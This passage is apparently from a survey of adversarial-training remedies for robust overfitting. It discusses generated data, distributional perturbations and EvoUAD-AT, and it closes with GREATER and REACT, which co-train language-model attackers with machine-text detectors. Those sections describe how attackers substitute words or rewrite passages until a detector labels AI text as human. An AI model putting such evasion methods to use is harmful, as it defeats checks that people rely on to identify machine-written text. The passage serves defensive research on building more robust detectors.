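A fixed set of generated images should only delay robust overfitting, because a network that is trained on the same images often enough can memorize them too. The length of the delay depends on how often each image is repeated. Dong, Yu and colleagues trained for the equivalent of 800 CIFAR-10 epochs, or 40 million images counting repeats, with seven generated images for every three real ones, so the network saw each generated image about 28 times and each real one about 240 times. On the standard schedule without extra data, robust overfitting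 begins after about 100 passes.

With 50 million generated images and the same amount of training, the network would see most of them at most once and could hardly memorize them. That should effectively remove the part of the gap that comes from repetition. The real images would still appear 240 times each unless the developer also reduced their share.

The direct evidence is consistent with this but limited. In Rice and colleagues' semi-supervised experiment, the curve was noisy but nearly flat with 500,000 extra images. The comparison of generated images gives only one accuracy per model, not separate figures for the best and final checkpoints, so we can't tell from it whether the gap between them closed. A better test would be to train on sets of different sizes for the same number of updates and check whether robust error always starts to rise after a similar number of passes through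 the data. Even an endless supply of generated images might not fully prevent overfitting, because a network could fit peculiarities of the generator that real photographs don't share.

### Training on a distribution of perturbations

PGD gives the network one perturbation per image at each update. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, replace it with a probability distribution p over the allowed set Δ:

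min over θ of E(x, y) [ max over p of { E(δ from p) [L(θ, x + δ, y)] + λH(p) } ]

H(p) is the entropy of the distribution, which is higher when the probability is more spread out, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term. Without this term, the distribution with the highest average loss would put all its probability on the single worst perturbation, because an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. The method would then reduce to ordinary adversarial training.

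Suppose an attacker can choose from only three perturbations, with losses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. The best probabilities for choosing each one are proportional to exp(loss/λ).

| λ | Loss 1.0 | Loss 0.9 | Loss 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 41% | 10% |

A small λ adds the second perturbation, which is almost as harmful as the first, but a large λ wastes training on the harmless third one. In the paper's experiments, robustness likewise improved as λ grew, then declined when λ became too large.

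Real images have too many possible perturbations to list, so the simplest version gives each pixel value its own mean m and spread s. It draws a random number r from a standard normal distribution and sets the change to ε·tanh(m + s·r), which always stays within the budget. The entropy term also discourages changes close to the edge of the budget, where FGSM puts nearly all of them. Finding m and s takes seven gradient steps per image, with five random draws in each. Two faster versions train a second network that either outputs m and s or turns random noise directly into a perturbation.

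The table gives the percentage of test images that a Wide ResNet-28-10 classified correctly under all six of the paper's white-box attacks, which did not include AutoAttack.

| Dataset and ε | PGD training | Distribution fitted per image | Second network, m and s | Second network, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.3 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 24.5 | 27.1 | 26.9 | 26.8 |
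| SVHN, 4/255 | 73.4 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 74.1 |

The gains of roughly 1 to 3 points don't seem to come from misleading gradients, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose from 54.4% to 56.3% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone. They also don't come from a stronger attack, since perturbations from the fitted distribution fooled a PGD-trained network only about as often as PGD did. These perturbations were more varied, however. The average distance between perturbed versions of the same image was 1.95, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts.

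Most of the advantage disappeared against a better baseline. When Dong, Deng and colleagues also tested their method with Rice and colleagues' settings and a Wide ResNet-34-10, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 54.2% for PGD training and between 54.4% and 55.0% for the three versions of their method. Early stopping alone can't explain the smaller gain, because the main experiments had already stopped training every network at epoch 76, right after the learning rate dropped. The larger network and different weight decay probably matter too.

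Because of that early stop, the main results also provide no evidence about robust overfitting. They do not test other norms or larger budgets either. The method addresses the narrower problem of dependence on one attack algorithm within a fixed budget.

### Evolving perturbations inside the network

Dong, Yu and colleagues vary the network's internal features instead of its pixels. Their method, EvoUAD-AT, borrows from evolution strategies, which try random variations, keep the best and search near them next time. For each training image, it works as follows:

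1. Run PGD as usual, and record the mean and spread of each feature channel for the attacked image.
2. Create eight variants by shifting those means and spreads at random, partly in the directions in which they moved during the attack.
3. Rank the variants by how far they move the network's prediction from its prediction on an easier version of the image.
4. Use the best four to update the search for this image, and remember the result for the next epoch.
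5. Train the network on the best two.

A variant may not correspond to any image within the pixel budget, so the network also trains on features that no permitted attack could produce. The full method adds one term that aligns feature statistics and predictions with those of the easier image, and another that aligns the gradients.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 52.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.9% for TRADES, and clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.8%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 37.4% at 4/255, compared with 35.0% for TRADES. The evolved features alone raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack to 50.5%, about half of the total gain over TRADES.

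Variety helps only if the perturbations resemble real attacks. Replacing the feature statistics with random ones lowered AutoAttack accuracy to between 43.3% and 47.9%, below plain TRADES. Running PGD from ten random starts and evolving the features both reached 50.4%, but PGD took 22.0 minutes per epoch and evolving the features took 3.2. The evolutionary search therefore seems to save time rather than produce better attacks.

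More varied perturbations also help less when the network is larger and the generated data is better. With one million generated images, EvoUAD-AT improved on Rebuffi and colleagues' method by 2.8 points for the ResNet-18 and 1.4 points for the Wide ResNet-28-10. It improved on Wang, Pang and colleagues' method, which uses EDM images, by 0.9 points for the same Wide ResNet and 0.7 points for the larger Wide ResNet.

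In a 200-epoch run with a steadily falling learning rate, Dong, Yu and colleagues found much less robust overfitting with their full method than with PGD training, as measured by 20-step PGD. Because they used the full method, it isn't clear which part of it reduced the overfitting.

Their own results don't support their further claim that the method substantially reduces catastrophic overfitting. With random-start FGSM at 10/255 and 12/255, accuracy under PGD was zero with or without the method. The method did raise N-FGSM's accuracy at 8/255 from 48.2% to 50.2%, but N-FGSM had not collapsed without it.

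There is modest evidence that networks trained at a budget of only 1/255 are robust to unfamiliar changes. They correctly classified 84.2% of images with common corruptions, such as noise and blur, compared with 80.5% for TRADES, but almost half of that difference also appeared on clean images.

### Text detectors and attackers that learn together

Detectors are often trained on too narrow a range of attacks, so two recent methods train the attacker alongside the detector. Both methods detect machine-generated text and are evaluated by attack success rate, the share of correctly flagged machine-written texts that the detector classifies as human-written after the attack.

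*Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector alongside an attacker, in a method called GREATER. The attacker has access only to the detector's output and uses a separate language model to estimate which words matter. It replaces those words one at a time until the detector classifies the text as human, then restores any original word whose replacement wasn't needed. Each training step updates both the attacker and the detector, which trains on the original and altered texts.

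*Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, 2026) uses only 32 to 256 labelled texts. The attacker in its REACT system is a small language model that rewrites whole passages. The attacker's prompt includes the most human-like text and the most machine-like text from a growing pool, according to a stand-in for the detector. The detector learns to label every rewrite as machine-written, even if a human wrote the original. A further loss term moves the detector's internal representations of a text and its rewrite together if the two have the same label and apart if they don't.

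The next table compares GREATER with training on a fixed set of altered texts. Mixed edits include look-alike characters and capitalization changes, and PWWS replaces important words with synonyms.

| Training | Mixed edits (%) | Paraphrasing (%) | PWWS (%) | GREATER's attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 34.7 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 96.6 |
| Mixed edits | 4.6 | 54.7 | 48.5 | 87.1 |
| Paraphrases | 32.3 | 6.3 | 49.1 | 84.3 |
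| GREATER | 8.9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 46.1 |

The two detectors trained on fixed attacks clearly overfit to those attacks. GREATER does well against all three outside attacks, but its own attacker still succeeds almost half the time, whereas a detector usually does best against its training attack. This happens because GREATER's attacker is much stronger than the others and can keep querying the detector until it succeeds.

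Updating the attacker seems essential. When Li, Zhang and colleagues trained on a fixed set of altered texts instead, paraphrasing attacks succeeded 34.1% of the time after six epochs, compared with 3.5% for the full method.

The headline improvement of 0.67 percentage points understates the result because it compares averages over different sets of attacks. GREATER's 5.5% covers all attacks, while the 6.2% for OUTFOX, an earlier detector, covers only the simpler text perturbations and leaves out the attacks that query the detector. On the text perturbations alone, GREATER averaged 1.8%. The next-best method tested on every attack averaged 15.7%.

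### Were the test attacks really new?

Only some of the attacks used to test GREATER were unseen under the labels that Bistroń and Piotrowski proposed, which require an unseen attack to be of a kind that training did not include. PWWS, TextFooler, BERTAttack and A2T all replace important words with plausible alternatives, as GREATER's attacker does, so their success rates of 5% to 6% are weak evidence of generalization. Paraphrasing, which reorders, merges and splits sentences, and the mixed edits, which change characters and formatting, are better tests. GREATER resisted both, although the detector trained on mixed edits resisted those edits better.

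Duan and colleagues tested REACT on four attacks: filling in masked words, paraphrasing, translating into German and back, and "humanizing". Humanizing prompts a language model with three pairs of human and machine texts, which is very close to REACT's training attack; the main difference is that it uses a much larger model, DeepSeek V3.2. Paraphrasing and back-translation use other tools but, like the training attack, rewrite whole passages, so filling in masked words differs most clearly from what REACT was trained on. None of the four attacks queries the detector and tries again, as GREATER's attacker does, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

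The four attacks had an average success rate of 10.0% against REACT, and 22.9% on RAID, the hardest of the four datasets. The ablation on RAID shows how much the choice of training attack matters.

| Training on RAID | Attack success, 128 texts (%) | Attack success, 256 texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.4 | 28.5 |
| Rewrites from a fixed prompt | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| Rewrites guided by examples (REACT) | 17.0 | 20.1 |

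Training on rewrites from a fixed prompt left the detector easier to fool than ordinary training did. A likely reason is that the detector learned the recognizable style of those rewrites. On the other three datasets, however, the same variant reduced attack success at every training-set size.

Duan and colleagues also independently tested GREATER, training it on 64 texts from RAID. Its performance fell close to chance under the humanizing attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues had trained it on 8,000 texts, so the failure may reflect a shortage of data as much as an unfamiliar attack.

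Attack success rates count only machine-written texts, so a detector that flagged everything would have a perfect rate of zero. With 32 training texts from RAID, GREATER had an accuracy of 53.9% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 65.9%. Flagging every text in that balanced test set would give 50% and 66.7%. Duan and colleagues sensibly leave detectors with less than 75% clean accuracy out of their robustness comparison. Success rates also don't measure whether a detector's scores had several peaks, so these results neither support nor weaken the proposed link between peaks and overfitting.

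### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Extra cost | Overfitting it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| One million generated images | Eight times as much training in Dong, Yu and colleagues' setup, plus generating the images | Robust |
| Distribution fitted to each image | Nearly five times the time of PGD training | Dependence on one attack within the budget |
| Distribution from a second network | None; about half the time of PGD training | Dependence on one attack within the budget |
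| EvoUAD-AT | About a fifth more time than TRADES, and 77 MB of memory for CIFAR-10 | Robust, but not catastrophic |
| GREATER | Many detector queries for each altered text | Attack-specific |
| REACT | One language-model rewrite per text in each adversarial epoch | Attack-specific |

Among the distributional methods, using a second network gives the best trade-off between robust accuracy and time. On CIFAR-10, it lowered robust accuracy by about half a point and took roughly a tenth of the time. Reducing computation weakens GREATER more. When Li, Zhang and colleagues limited its attacker to the minimum number of queries during training, the success rate of paraphrasing rose from 3.5% to 10.8%. REACT needs little computation mainly because its training sets are small. With 256 texts and three adversarial epochs, it needs only 768 rewrites, but with GREATER's 8,000 texts it would need 24,000.
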